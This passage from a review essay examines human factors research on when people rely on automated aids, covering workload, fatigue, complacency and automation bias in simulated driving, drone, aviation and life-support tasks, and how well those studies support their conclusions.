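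Kirlik developed this explanation after seeing what five people did, and he couldn't measure the actual penalty for a delayed message. His units also represent mission success and leave out effort. Even someone who didn't mind hard work would have had good reason to leave this autopilot off. The model shows that the drawbacks of engaging automation can outweigh its benefits, but not that people were trying to save effort. In the journal version, Kirlik (1993) presents the method as a way to predict what a well-adapted operator will do. An operator could arrive at the same strategy by trial and error, without calculating anything.

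### Whether busy people use automation more

If people use automation to save effort, extra work should make them use it more, at least when it is easy to switch on. Victor Riley tested this in experiments he reported in 1994. College students tracked a target on a screen while classifying characters, and could hand the classifying over to automation. When Riley made the tracking harder, they did not use the automation more. He repeated the experiment with pilots. They used the automation much more than the students had, but they didn't use it more when the tracking was harder either.

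When Riley and two colleagues asked pilots why they had used the autopilot and similar systems during simulated flights, the pilots named workload and urgency as the two most important reasons. They may have been wrong about their own reasons, but the harder tracking in Riley's experiments had only a slight effect on performance, so it may not have added enough work to make using the automation worthwhile. The difference between pilots and students is harder to dismiss. Parasuraman and Riley concluded that large differences between people make the use of automation difficult to predict, and a pilot who has spent years with autopilots may switch one on out of habit, however busy she is.

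Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 active-duty military aviators perform several simulated flight tasks at once, four of which they could automate. The researchers recorded when the aviators engaged the automation on their own initiative and when they did so because the system prompted them. They called the second behaviour compliance, a term that has a different meaning in alarm research. Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. Their unprompted use of automation depended on the task, and they engaged it most readily for tracking and managing resources.

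The effort of deciding whether to use automation could explain the effect of prompts. A busy pilot may have no attention to spare for that decision, and a prompt largely removes the need to make it. If so, busy people may use automation more only when someone else has made the decision easy.

But the aviators did not rate their workload as lower when they used the automation more, which is some evidence against the idea that they used it to save effort. Their performance scores did rise, by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on. They may have put the effort they saved into the remaining tasks, and so performed better at the same workload. The experiment, with only 17 aviators, could also have been too small to detect a modest reduction in workload.

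### Overload in a drone simulation

Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) report the clearest result against the simple prediction in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*. They expected overloaded people to depend more on a fairly reliable aid to conserve their mental resources, but found a tendency to depend on it less. Lin's dissertation describes in detail an experiment with the same design and number of participants.

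In that experiment, 101 students each managed four simulated drones for an hour. They had two main jobs. One was to count the diamonds in an image containing 19 to 26 symbols and choose the right number from eight options within 30 seconds. The other was to decide within 20 seconds whether to authorise a weapon release, which meant telling hostile tanks from friendly ones in a degraded picture. An automated aid recommended an answer in both jobs and was right 80% of the time. The experiment varied both the students' workload and how the system used the aid's recommendations. Some students faced about 6 tasks a minute and others about 14, and the extra tasks were side jobs such as answering radio calls and comparing pairs of digits. For some students, the system waited until they had accepted or changed a recommendation before acting. For others, it acted on the recommendation automatically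 unless they intervened in time.

The extra tasks did overload people. Their average NASA-TLX workload score rose from 46.2 to 57.1, and their distress also rose. The table shows how their performance on the two main tasks changed.

| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, both jobs | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Agreement with the aid, both jobs | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Agreement with the aid, weapon release only | 75.4% | 70.5% |
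| Items never opened, average per job | 3.9 | 8.4 |

The drop in agreement across both jobs fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051). But the effect of demand differed significantly between the jobs, with nearly all of the drop in the harder weapon-release job. Students averaged 75.7% correct in that job, but would have scored about 80% by accepting all of the aid's recommendations.

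It is less clear that overload made the students more reluctant to take advice. Lin measured reliance as agreement with the aid, so part of the drop may only reflect the students' own answers getting worse. For students who had to approve each recommendation, items that ran out of time also lowered their reliance scores. A student who accepted 76% of the recommendations she answered, but ran out of time on 5 items in every 100, would score about 72% without any change in how she treated advice. For students whose system acted by itself, the formula had no category for such items, so an item that nobody looked at may have counted as agreement. The scores could therefore have been too low for the first group and too high for the second.

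The unopened items fit the effort view fairly well. Lin suggests that overloaded students may have lowered their goals, as Hockey's model would allow, and leaving an item unopened takes even less effort than opening it and accepting the recommendation. Students also left more items unopened when the system would act by itself (7.1 on average, against 5.1). They may have been relying on the automation completely, since the recommendation went through without any action from them. But they didn't report a lower workload with the more automatic system.

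The behavior of conscientious students is the hardest to explain as saving effort. Among overloaded students doing the weapon-release job, those who scored higher on conscientiousness agreed with the aid less (correlation −0.37) and left fewer items unopened (−0.29). Neither relationship appeared when demand was low. Lin and colleagues think these students responded to the pressure by taking charge themselves. In Hockey's terms, they accepted more strain to protect the goal. But in this job, their extra effort may have gone into overriding an aid that was more accurate than the average student.

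The extra work kept these students busy but did not necessarily tire them. Even in the quieter condition, Lin found no significant loss of task engagement over the hour, so a two-hour drone simulation with little to do is a better test of the effects of fatigue.

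## Whether fatigue makes people use automation more or less

Two experiments on this question had opposite results. In a driving simulator, people who arrived tired were more likely to let the car drive. In a drone simulation, people agreed less with an automated aid as a dull two-hour mission went on and their engagement fell. The psychologist Gerald Matthews worked on both experiments, and he and his colleagues had predicted that agreement with the drone aid would rise.

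Neither experiment isolates the effect of fatigue. The researchers compared drivers who happened to be tired with drivers who weren't, rather than tiring some of them out before offering them automation. The drone operators became tired during the experiment, but they were also getting used to the aid.

### Drivers who could switch the automation on

*Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2012) examines whether drivers can use automation to manage their own fatigue. In earlier experiments, drivers who had to use full automation had lost alertness. Drivers who can choose might feel more in control and hand over the driving only when they need a break.

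All participants drove for 35 minutes in monotonous conditions. One group could switch on full automation, and the other had none. Nobody could use automation in the last five minutes, when drivers had to respond to a sudden emergency. Participants answered questions about their mood, fatigue and workload before and after the drive. Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, adds that drivers used the automation for five minutes at a time. At most six such periods could fit into the first 30 minutes.

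Matthews, in *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*, gives 184 participants for this experiment in one place and 91 in another. The smaller figure probably refers only to the group without automation, because the group that had the option contained 93 drivers (44 who used the automation and 49 who didn't), which leaves 91 of the 184.

The comparison between the two groups is the stronger evidence, because the researchers decided who would have the option. The option reduced neither fatigue nor stress. Drivers who had it were also slower to start steering in the emergency, even though everyone was driving manually by then.

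These results are about having the option to use automation, and more than half of the drivers who had it never used it. Suppose the group with the option started steering a tenth of a second later on average (an invented figure). If the option made no difference to the drivers who never used it, the 44 who did must have started about 0.21 seconds later on average. Any relief that users got from the automation would likewise appear at only about half its size in the group average, making it easier to miss. But Neubauer and colleagues suggest that optional automation may be distracting. If deciding whether to press the button is distracting, the option could have slowed some drivers who never pressed it.

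An earlier review by the same group, *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2010), covered three simulator studies and also concluded that voluntary control of automation does not protect drivers from fatigue. The review may well include some of the same drivers, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Who chose to use it

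Neubauer and colleagues report that, among drivers who had the option of using automation, those who were fatigued before the drive were more likely to choose it. Nobody assigned these drivers to be tired, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their choice. A student who had slept badly might want a rest from steering, but so might one who was bored by the experiment or didn't like driving. The link may also be too weak to predict what a particular driver will do. In a group of 93, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough for statistical significance but accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

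More basically, the sources disagree about whether fatigue increases or reduces the use of automation. In both of his talks, Matthews says that engagement before the drive predicted greater use. He also treats low engagement as central to fatigue, so he appears to be claiming that less fatigued drivers used automation more. Engagement and fatigue could both predict greater use if the researchers measured tiredness separately and some drivers were tired but keen. A simpler explanation is that a word such as "low" is missing from the slides.

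The journal article is probably more reliable, because it was peer reviewed and the group repeated its version of the finding in a later journal paper. But only the drivers' scores could show which version is right, and until someone checks them, this experiment is weak evidence that tired people hand more control to automation.

Distress also rose more during the drive among drivers who used the automation than among those who didn't. Neubauer and colleagues conclude that using automation increased distress, but this goes further than their evidence allows. Questionnaires before and after the drive can't show which came first, and a driver who was getting fed up after a quarter of an hour might have switched the automation on for that reason. Matthews tentatively suggests a "vicious cycle", in which people use automation because they feel bad and then feel worse.

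He also calls the users' way of coping with the drive dysfunctional. The questionnaire distinguished between focusing on the task, focusing on one's emotions, and avoidance. Here, too, it is hard to tell cause from effect. A driver who let the car drive for twenty minutes had less of a task to focus on, so her low score for task focus may partly reflect her use of the automation.

### Drivers who tire easily

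Neubauer and colleagues also measured personality with the Driver Stress Inventory, a 48-question survey covering aggression, dislike of driving, hazard monitoring, thrill seeking and fatigue-proneness, which is a lasting disposition to tire at the wheel. Fatigue-prone drivers ended the drive more fatigued and stressed than others, especially if they had used the automation.

In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), some of the same researchers later assigned 180 drivers to manual driving, automated speed control or full automation. They expected automation to be especially fatiguing for fatigue-prone drivers. These drivers did become more fatigued than others, and above all more tired, but the difference did not depend on the level of automation.

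Automation did extra harm to fatigue-prone drivers only when drivers chose whether to use it, not when researchers chose for them. This would fit if the fatigue-prone drivers who switched it on were already feeling worse. But the later experiment was not an exact repeat, because the earlier result was partly about distress, while the report of the later one covers tiredness, confusion, muscular symptoms and the wish for comfort. Automation might still make fatigue-prone drivers more distressed without making them more tired.

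### Drone operators who agreed less over time

Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, studied 131 students who each ran a two-hour mission with several simulated drones. They took the simulation that Lin had used to overload people, but set only about two tasks a minute so that the students would have too little to do. The two main tasks were again counting diamonds and telling hostile tanks from friendly ones, each with 60 images spread over the two hours.

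Every student had to confirm or change the aid's recommendation before time ran out. The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% of the time for the other 64. The researchers chose figures on either side of 70% because a review of 20 earlier studies had found that an aid less reliable than that tends to be worse than no aid.

The students' task engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations, while their distress didn't change significantly. They rated their workload at about 40 out of 100 with the unreliable aid and 32 with the reliable one, so they were not overworked. This pattern fits passive fatigue well. However, they answered the first questionnaire before an hour of training, so some of the drop in engagement may have happened before the mission started.

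Their accuracy on the tank images also fell. The table shows the change from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations.

| Minutes into the mission | Reliable aid | Unreliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

In the last 15 minutes, both groups were about as accurate as they had been at the start, so they could still do the task after two hours of monotony. The students could see on the map that their drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort.

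Wohleber and colleagues found that, for the tank images, students agreed with the aid less over the two hours whether or not it was reliable, though agreement fell less when it was reliable. The researchers had predicted that tired students would save effort by relying on the aid more. Given the aid's accuracy, students tended to agree with it too much at the beginning and too little by the end. For the diamond images, agreement went up and down without a clear trend.

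### Whether the fall in agreement was a fall in reliance

The students' accuracy fell for much of the mission, and that alone could have lowered their agreement with the aid, but the pattern of results counts against this explanation. Suppose a student ignores the aid completely. If she is right with probability $p$ and the aid with probability $r$, and their errors are unrelated, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability

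$$pr + (1-p)(1-r) = (1-r) + (2r-1)\,p$$

Each percentage point of accuracy she loses therefore lowers agreement by $2r-1$ points, which is about 0.73 points with the reliable aid and 0.2 with the unreliable one. If her accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, her agreement would fall from 72% to 57% with the reliable aid, but only from 56% to 52% with the unreliable one.

Agreement fell further with the unreliable aid. Worsening answers alone could explain this only if accuracy had fallen nearly four times as far in that group as in the group with the reliable aid, but the drop was at most about twice as large in the table's units. The changes in accuracy and agreement also didn't follow each other closely over time. It therefore seems likely that the students came to treat the aid differently.

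Students left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, which may also have lowered the agreement scores. But the two groups didn't differ in how many they left unopened, so this can't easily explain why agreement fell further in one of them.

The selection and order of images may also have distorted the results. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, and the aid's accuracy varied slightly between periods. If every student saw the same images in the same order, a few unusually hard ones would have shifted the whole group's average, and testing more students would not have corrected this. This could explain some of the fluctuations, but it could explain a fall over two hours only if the hard images happened to come in an order that produced one.

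### Whether fatigue caused it

Even if the students did rely on the aid less, fatigue may not have been the reason. After two hours they had seen far more of its mistakes than at the start, and even an alert person should learn to agree less often with an aid that is wrong four times in ten. This would explain why agreement fell further with the unreliable aid.

Learning is an imperfect explanation. The students had already trained for about an hour with an aid of the same reliability, and if they were simply learning how good the aid was, their agreement with it should have settled at an appropriate level instead of falling below it. But Dzindolet and her colleagues found that people came to distrust even a good aid after seeing it make errors, and the drone operators may have done the same. They may also have become more confident in their ability to recognise the tanks.

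The researchers' explanation is that students treated evaluating the aid as one more task and dropped it as they got tired. Matthews calls this "task-shedding", again with a question mark. If students still examined the images themselves, dropping the aid saved them little effort and lost them some useful help.

Confirming every recommendation without looking at the tanks would have taken the least effort. Confirming and choosing the other answer each took one click, so a student who wanted to do as little as possible had no reason to override the aid. But the students were supposed to make sure that the aid had identified the tanks correctly, and a researcher had checked during training that they followed the rules. If they felt obliged to inspect each image anyway, the aid saved them very little work. The idea that they ignored it to save effort therefore assumes that they were still conscientious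 enough to look.

The researchers compared students' engagement after the mission with their behaviour in its second hour, and found no significant link between engagement and agreement with the aid on either kind of image. If fatigue made people stop using the aid, one would expect the least engaged students to have agreed with it least. Less engaged students did leave more of the diamond images unopened.

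The overloaded students in Lin's experiment showed the same pattern more clearly. Matthews reports that engagement had almost no correlation with agreement with the aid (0.04 for the diamond images and −0.01 for the tank images), but was negatively correlated with leaving images unopened (−0.41 and −0.31). Disengaged people seem to skip more items, but take about as much advice as anyone else on the items they open.

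These comparisons between people weaken the case for fatigue, because the two best reasons for blaming it were that engagement fell and that agreement fell with it. They don't rule out an effect of fatigue over time. Nearly everyone in the two-hour mission may have become tired enough to change how they used the aid, and the remaining differences in engagement may have been too small or too poorly measured to matter.

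### After a night without sleep

Losing sleep might have a stronger effect than two dull hours. In 2011, Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which people supervised a simulated process with an automated aid that helped them identify and deal with faults. Each person did this once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aid did more of the work for some people than for others.

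The aids helped people keep up their performance without sleep, and the more automated aid helped more. Surprisingly, people were more careful with the aid when they were short of sleep, and less prone to complacency and automation bias. The tradeoff was that they did worse on a secondary task and were at greater risk of doing badly when they had to manage without the aid.

This counts against the idea that tired people generally stop checking. It fits Hockey's account, in which people can work harder to protect their main goal while neglecting other things. Someone who has been awake all night knows she is impaired and may try to compensate, whereas someone who has gradually lost interest over a quiet afternoon may not notice or may not care enough to try.

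The experiment doesn't establish that sleepy drivers will watch their automation well. The participants knew they were in an experiment on a demanding system, and they had something to do. A driver on an empty road at four in the morning may mean to be careful and fall asleep anyway. The experiment also doesn't show whether sleepy people are more likely to choose automation, since it is mainly about how carefully they check an aid they already have.

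### Automation that removes work and automation that adds it

The driving and drone results would be compatible if tired people use automation when it takes work away and ignore it when it gives them something else to check. Drivers who switched on full automation did not have to steer or control their speed for five minutes. Drone operators still had to examine each image, and also had a recommendation to consider.

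If fatigue makes every kind of work harder, a tired driver saves more effort by handing over control, but a tired operator who has to examine images anyway finds it more burdensome to consider automated advice as well. Fatigue can therefore make people more likely to use automation that takes over a task and less likely to use automation that only advises them.

This is a hypothesis, and the two experiments can't test it, because they differed in almost everything that matters.

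| | Driving experiment | Drone experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Drove the car for five minutes at a time | Recommended an answer for each image |
| What was left for the person | Little, until manual control returned | Examining the image and confirming or changing the answer |
| How researchers measured reliance | Whether the driver used the automation | How often the operator confirmed its recommendation |
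| Where the fatigue came from | Whatever had tired people before the drive | The mission itself |
| What the researchers compared | More and less tired drivers | Earlier and later parts of the mission |

Any of the last three differences could have produced the contrast. Fatigue may affect the decision to switch a system on differently from the decision to agree with advice, even when both save the same amount of effort. Someone who arrives tired after a bad night may want relief, while someone bored by the task itself may welcome something to do. The drivers also had only one short drive to learn about the automation, while the drone operators had two hours to lose confidence in theirs.

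Some of the drone results fit the hypothesis. Students rated their workload higher with the unreliable aid, which suggests that dealing with its mistakes took effort, and they moved away from that aid the most. But alert students would also have moved away from it as they learned how unreliable it was.

Other results don't fit as well. The aid for counting diamonds also left students to do the checking, yet their agreement with it didn't steadily decline. Perhaps comparing two numbers was so easy that students gained nothing by ignoring the aid, whereas judging whether it had marked the right tanks took more thought. That is plausible, but one could find a similar explanation for nearly any difference between two tasks. The lack of a link between engagement and agreement is harder to explain.

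The two experiments may not conflict. If Matthews's slides are correct, and the more engaged drivers used the automation more, then both experiments suggest that disengaged participants relied on it less. The hypothesis would then explain a conflict created by an error in summarising the first experiment. The article's version is more likely to be right, but a single correlation is weak evidence for a conflict.

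### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use one task and two kinds of automation, and would make people tired before they used either. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to spend two hours on either a monotonous task without any aid or something varied with regular breaks. Everyone would then classify the same tank images. Tired and rested people would start with the same experience of the automation, because none of them would have used it before.

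For half of each group, the automation would classify images without the person having to examine them. The other half would have to give their own answer before seeing a recommendation and deciding whether to change it. Both systems would be equally accurate, start switched off, and run for five minutes after one press of a button. The researchers could then measure whether people switched on each system, rather than compare switching on one with agreeing with the other.

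Recording people's own answers first would also help show whether they agreed with the aid because they followed it or because they had already reached the same answer. If a tired person is less accurate but changes her answer just as often when the aid disagrees, she has not become less willing to take advice. The researchers should count unanswered images separately and ask about engagement and sleepiness before and after the two hours.

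The competing explanations predict different results.

| If fatigue mainly… | System that does the task | System that only advises |
|---|---|---|
| makes effort less attractive | Tired people use it more | Tired people use it less |
| lowers people's confidence in themselves | Tired people use it more | Tired people use it more |
| makes people carry on as they are | Tired people use it less | Tired people use it less |
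| has no effect, and experience explains the drone result | No difference | No difference |

The proposed reconciliation requires the pattern in the top row, in which tired people both hand over more and ignore advice. Neither result would be enough alone, because a loss of self-confidence would also make people hand over more, and people who are reluctant to change anything would also leave the advice switched off.

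The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 40% of rested people would choose each system for their first five minutes, and that fatigue would raise this to 55% for the system that does the task and lower it to 25% for the one that only advises. The researchers would need about 320 people, 80 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference from one choice per person. Recording several choices from each person would reduce that number, but the later choices would again reflect both fatigue and what people had learned about the system.

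Many aids used in practice are closer to a third system, which would show its recommendation at once and let people accept it without looking at the image. This could save as much effort as the system that does the task, if people were willing to stop checking. If tired people avoided the aid when they had to answer first but used this one heavily, then the fall in the drone operators' agreement would have depended on the operators still feeling obliged to look.

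## The view that monitors miss failures because their attention is elsewhere

A person monitoring an automated system usually has other things to do. A pilot talks to air traffic control while the autopilot flies, and a driver using lane-keeping may be reading road signs and answering her children. Some researchers think this is the main reason people miss failures. They argue that a person has limited attention and gives most of it to the tasks that depend on her, so she watches a system less and less if it seems to work without her. She may then miss a failure even when she is wide awake and working hard.

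If monitors miss failures because their attention is on other tasks, they should catch failures easily when watching is their only job. If they miss failures because they are bored or drowsy, taking away their other tasks should make them miss more.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tried both arrangements in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In the first of their two experiments, non-pilots did three simplified cockpit tasks at once on a computer, which NASA had developed for research. They steered a drifting target back to the centre of the screen with a joystick, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched a set of engine gauges. An automated system corrected most of the malfunctions that appeared on the gauges, and participants were supposed to notice and correct any it missed.

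The experiment varied how consistent the automation was. For some people, it corrected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone did four 30-minute sessions.

People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

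Time on task alone can't easily explain this, because both groups did the same three tasks for the same length of time, and the automation failed about equally often across the groups. The second experiment counts against the possibility that changes in reliability kept people more alert. People in that experiment had only the gauges to watch, and they caught failures very well whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Watching gauges for half an hour is duller than watching them while steering and managing fuel, so if dullness had caused the misses in the first experiment, there should have been at least as many in the second.

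The automation in these experiments was unreliable by the standards of real equipment. Even at the higher reliability level, it left two malfunctions uncorrected every ten minutes, so people were often reminded that it needed watching. This makes the neglect in the first experiment more striking, but it weakens the second experiment as evidence about long, quiet watches, such as those of a pilot who may not see a failure in a year.

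A person's attention can also be elsewhere while her eyes are on the display. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges from the side of the screen to the centre, and people still missed failures. The same year, Jacqueline Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the steering task, so that anyone who was steering was also looking at them, but people still missed failures. A person can therefore miss a failure because she is thinking about something else, even though a camera tracking her gaze would record that she was watching.

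### A single failure

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. This avoided the 1993 experiments' frequent reminders that the automation could fail. But each participant gave only one result, caught or missed, so the researchers had to compare how many people caught an early failure with how many caught a late one.

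Some people watched the engine gauges while steering and managing fuel, some watched only the gauges, and some did only a much simpler monitoring task.

| What people had to do | Failure in the first 10 minutes or the last 10 |
|---|---|
| Watch the gauges while doing two other tasks | More people caught the early failure |
| Watch the gauges only | No difference |
| Watch a simple display only | More people caught the early failure |

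The first two rows match what the attention view predicts. Only the people with other work gradually stopped watching the gauges.

The bottom row is harder to explain this way, because these people also got worse and had nothing else to attend to. Their decline looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement. Their attention probably wandered to their own thoughts, but if that counts as "attention elsewhere", the phrase covers every possible miss and no longer explains why competing tasks matter. It seems more likely that there are two ways to miss a failure, and that the gauges were interesting enough to hold people's attention for half an hour while the simple display wasn't. If so, the results for the gauges may not carry over to duller displays or to watches of several hours.

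### How people come to check less

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) present the most developed version of the attention view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation.

This view starts with complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive when using a particular system. The tendency is stronger when the system is more autonomous, reliable and consistent. It also depends on the person's personality and general attitude to technology. A driver who likes gadgets and has a smooth lane-keeping system would have a high potential for complacency, even if she has not yet neglected anything.

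The driver is more likely to take her attention away from the car when she has several things to do at once. Whether she is tired or poorly motivated also matters. In this model, fatigue acts by changing where her attention goes.

The driver's attention then shifts, perhaps without her noticing. She may look at the road less often, which is complacency in the usual sense, or she may look at it but give too little weight to anything that contradicts the system, which is closer to automation bias. In both cases, she knows less than she should about what the car is doing.

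An operator's inattention usually has no consequences, because the system is working. If the system fails, she may do nothing because no warning sounded (an omission error). If it gives her a wrong recommendation, she may follow it (a commission error).

The model also includes feedback. Each time she neglects the system and nothing goes wrong, her tendency to neglect it grows, which some psychologists call learned carelessness. Noticing a failure reduces that tendency, but good systems rarely fail, so this happens much less often. This may be why constant automation led to more misses in 1993. With variable automation, occasional runs of failures would have interrupted the drift towards checking less.

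Nobody has to be lazy or foolish for this to happen. Suppose an operator has no idea how often a system fails, and estimates the chance from experience. A standard formula for this situation, Laplace's rule of succession, puts her estimate after $n$ checks without a failure at

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Suppose also that, given everything else she has to do, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding a failure is at least 2%. After 49 uneventful checks, her estimate falls just below 2%, and she sensibly stops. But if the real chance is 4% per check, about one operator in seven would see no failure in the first 49 checks. Those operators would stop checking when they ought to continue, and without further checks they would discover the mistake only when a missed failure caused harm.

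An operator who stops checking a system never learns that it is worse than she thought. Gao and Lee described a similar trap, in which an operator switches a system off and so doesn't find out when it has improved.

### Experts and practice

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that experts as well as beginners neglect to monitor automation, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. They say automation bias also affects both beginners and experts, in teams as well as alone, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

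Some of the evidence on experts comes from a study in which Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid that warned them when two aircraft were going to come too close. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reviews this work and notes that the controllers did worse with the imperfect aid than with none. They could spot conflicts by hand, so it is unlikely that they missed them for lack of skill, and more likely that they had stopped looking.

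The word "cannot" may still be too strong. Parasuraman and Manzey were reviewing a limited set of training methods, and the failure of those methods doesn't show that none could work. According to their own model, practice with automation that nearly always works should make complacency worse, because operators learn from each uneventful session that checking is unnecessary. People who experience failures during training do check more afterwards. So it is quite possible that experts are complacent because of the kind of experience they have had, and that different experience would make them less so.

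### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray, who had worked with Lee on the pasteurisation experiments, objected to how researchers were identifying complacency. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that even an optimal observer misses some failures, so a missed failure shows complacency only if the person checked less often than an optimal observer would have.

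The argument has two parts, one about cost and the other about time. Checking has a cost, since it takes attention away from something else. Suppose that a check costs 1 unit and a missed failure costs 50. If there is a 1% chance that a check will reveal a failure, the average benefit of checking is 0.5, which is less than it costs. At a 4% chance the average benefit is 2, and checking pays. In general, if $p$ is the chance of finding a failure, $L$ the loss from missing it and $c$ the cost of a check, a person should check only if

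$$pL > c$$

which in this example means whenever $p$ is above 2%. A driver who looks away from a system that has a 1% chance of failing is therefore making a good decision by these numbers, and will still sometimes be looking away when it fails. But if the missed failure is a crash that costs 5,000 units, she should check whenever the chance is above 0.02%. The right amount of checking for a laboratory gauge could be far too little for a car.

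People can also look at a failure without recognising it. If they recognise it only half the time, a check is worth half as much, and the threshold in the first example rises from 2% to 4%. A badly designed display that makes failures harder to recognise can therefore make it reasonable to check less.

The argument also depends on how often an operator can look. John Senders, who studied how people watch dials, applied a result from communication engineering. To follow a needle that swings up to $W$ times a second, an operator has to look at it at least $2W$ times a second. If each look takes 0.8 seconds, a steering target that swings up to once every two seconds needs a look every second, which uses 80% of the operator's time. A fuel display that swings up to once every eight seconds needs a look every four seconds, which uses the other 20%. An operator who has to watch a third display as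 well will miss things on at least one of the three, however well she organises herself.

These considerations make the results from 1993 harder to interpret. Suppose each uncorrected malfunction stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. A person who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch 33% of the failures, and one who looked every 12 seconds would catch 83%. The two groups detected failures at almost exactly these rates, but the rates don't show which way of watching was better. Moray later called people "sceptical" if they check more than an optimal observer would. Perhaps the people with variable automation were sceptical, and those with constant automation checked about as often as was optimal.

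The experiment still shows that at least one group wasn't using the best strategy. Overall, the automation failed about equally often in the two groups, and people had the same other tasks, so it would be surprising if the best strategy caught a third of the failures in one group and four-fifths in the other. Comparing how well the groups did the steering and fuel management could show which was further from the best strategy. If the people who caught more failures did just as well at these tasks, the others could have checked the automation more without neglecting anything else. But if the people who caught more did worse at them, they may have been checking too much.

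People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure, but this doesn't settle the question, because they had no other task to neglect. An optimal observer in their position would have looked at the gauges all the time. Moray and Inagaki could explain the contrast between the two experiments without mentioning complacency, since people checked the gauges less when checking took attention away from other tasks.

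In Moray and Inagaki's account, even an optimal observer misses failures because she is looking at something else. This is a serious objection to calling the misses complacency, but a much weaker objection to the idea that people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere. Moray and Inagaki disagree with Parasuraman about whether the observer should have been looking elsewhere.

### Counting the checks

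To meet the objection, researchers had to record what operators checked rather than infer neglect from missed failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The readings needed to confirm the diagnosis were hidden until participants called them up on the screen, so the computer recorded everything they checked.

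For each fault, the researchers determined in advance which readings were needed to confirm the aid's diagnosis. If confirming a leak takes four readings and a participant calls up three, she has done 75% of the required checking. Researchers can calculate this figure even when the aid is right, whereas they can measure detection rates only when it fails. The figure also distinguishes careless participants from those who were careful but unlucky.

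Participants checked less than they needed to, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. As Parasuraman and Manzey's model would predict, neglect made the error more likely, but some people avoided it despite incomplete checks.

This measure answers the complaint that there was no standard, but the standard isn't quite the one Moray and Inagaki wanted. Bahner and her colleagues counted the readings someone would need to check to be sure of the diagnosis. An optimal observer might decide that being sure isn't worth the time, particularly if the aid has always been right so far and there are other tasks to keep up with, as there were for the participants. A person who checked three of four readings may therefore have been behaving optimally given what she knew. The answer is most convincing where the instructions or the stakes require a full check, as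 they would in a spacecraft.

The measure also can't detect people who look without taking anything in. In later experiments by Manzey's group, some of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed, so they scored perfectly on checking even though the readings contradicted the aid. They may have assumed that the aid was right and seen what they expected to see. Their error resembles that of people who missed failures on gauges in the middle of the screen, and it suggests that instructions to check more often would fix only part of the problem.

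Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same approach and found that people who had been awake for more than 20 hours were more careful with an automated aid. Their result therefore reflects how much people checked rather than luck.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more radical criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that complacency is a label that explains nothing. An investigator who says that a ship's crew failed to notice they were off course because they were complacent has only described the failure again in words that sound like psychology. Complacency is usually defined with words such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which need explaining just as much. Dekker and Hollnagel compared this with folk psychology, in which people explain what somebody does by naming a trait.

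They also thought such explanations were impossible to refute. An investigator who knows that a crew missed something can always say the crew was complacent, and nothing in the accident could show otherwise. People then apply the label to any failure to notice something, which tends to put the blame on the operator.

In a 2008 reply, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of complacency, situation awareness, mental workload and trust, arguing that each has a large body of experimental evidence behind it. Researchers can measure them separately from performance and use them to make predictions that could turn out to be false. The concepts also help designers decide what to do, because someone who misses a failure because she has too much to do needs different help from someone who trusts the system too much.

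Dekker and Hollnagel are right about accident reports whose only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed something. Calling the crew complacent adds nothing in these cases because, as Moray and Inagaki argue, the crew might have missed it even while watching as well as anyone could.

But the criticism doesn't apply to the better experiments. Bahner and her colleagues call a participant complacent if she skipped some of the readings she needed, which they can establish before anyone knows whether the aid was wrong. The 1993 results would also have counted heavily against the attention view if people had missed just as many failures when they had only the gauges to watch.

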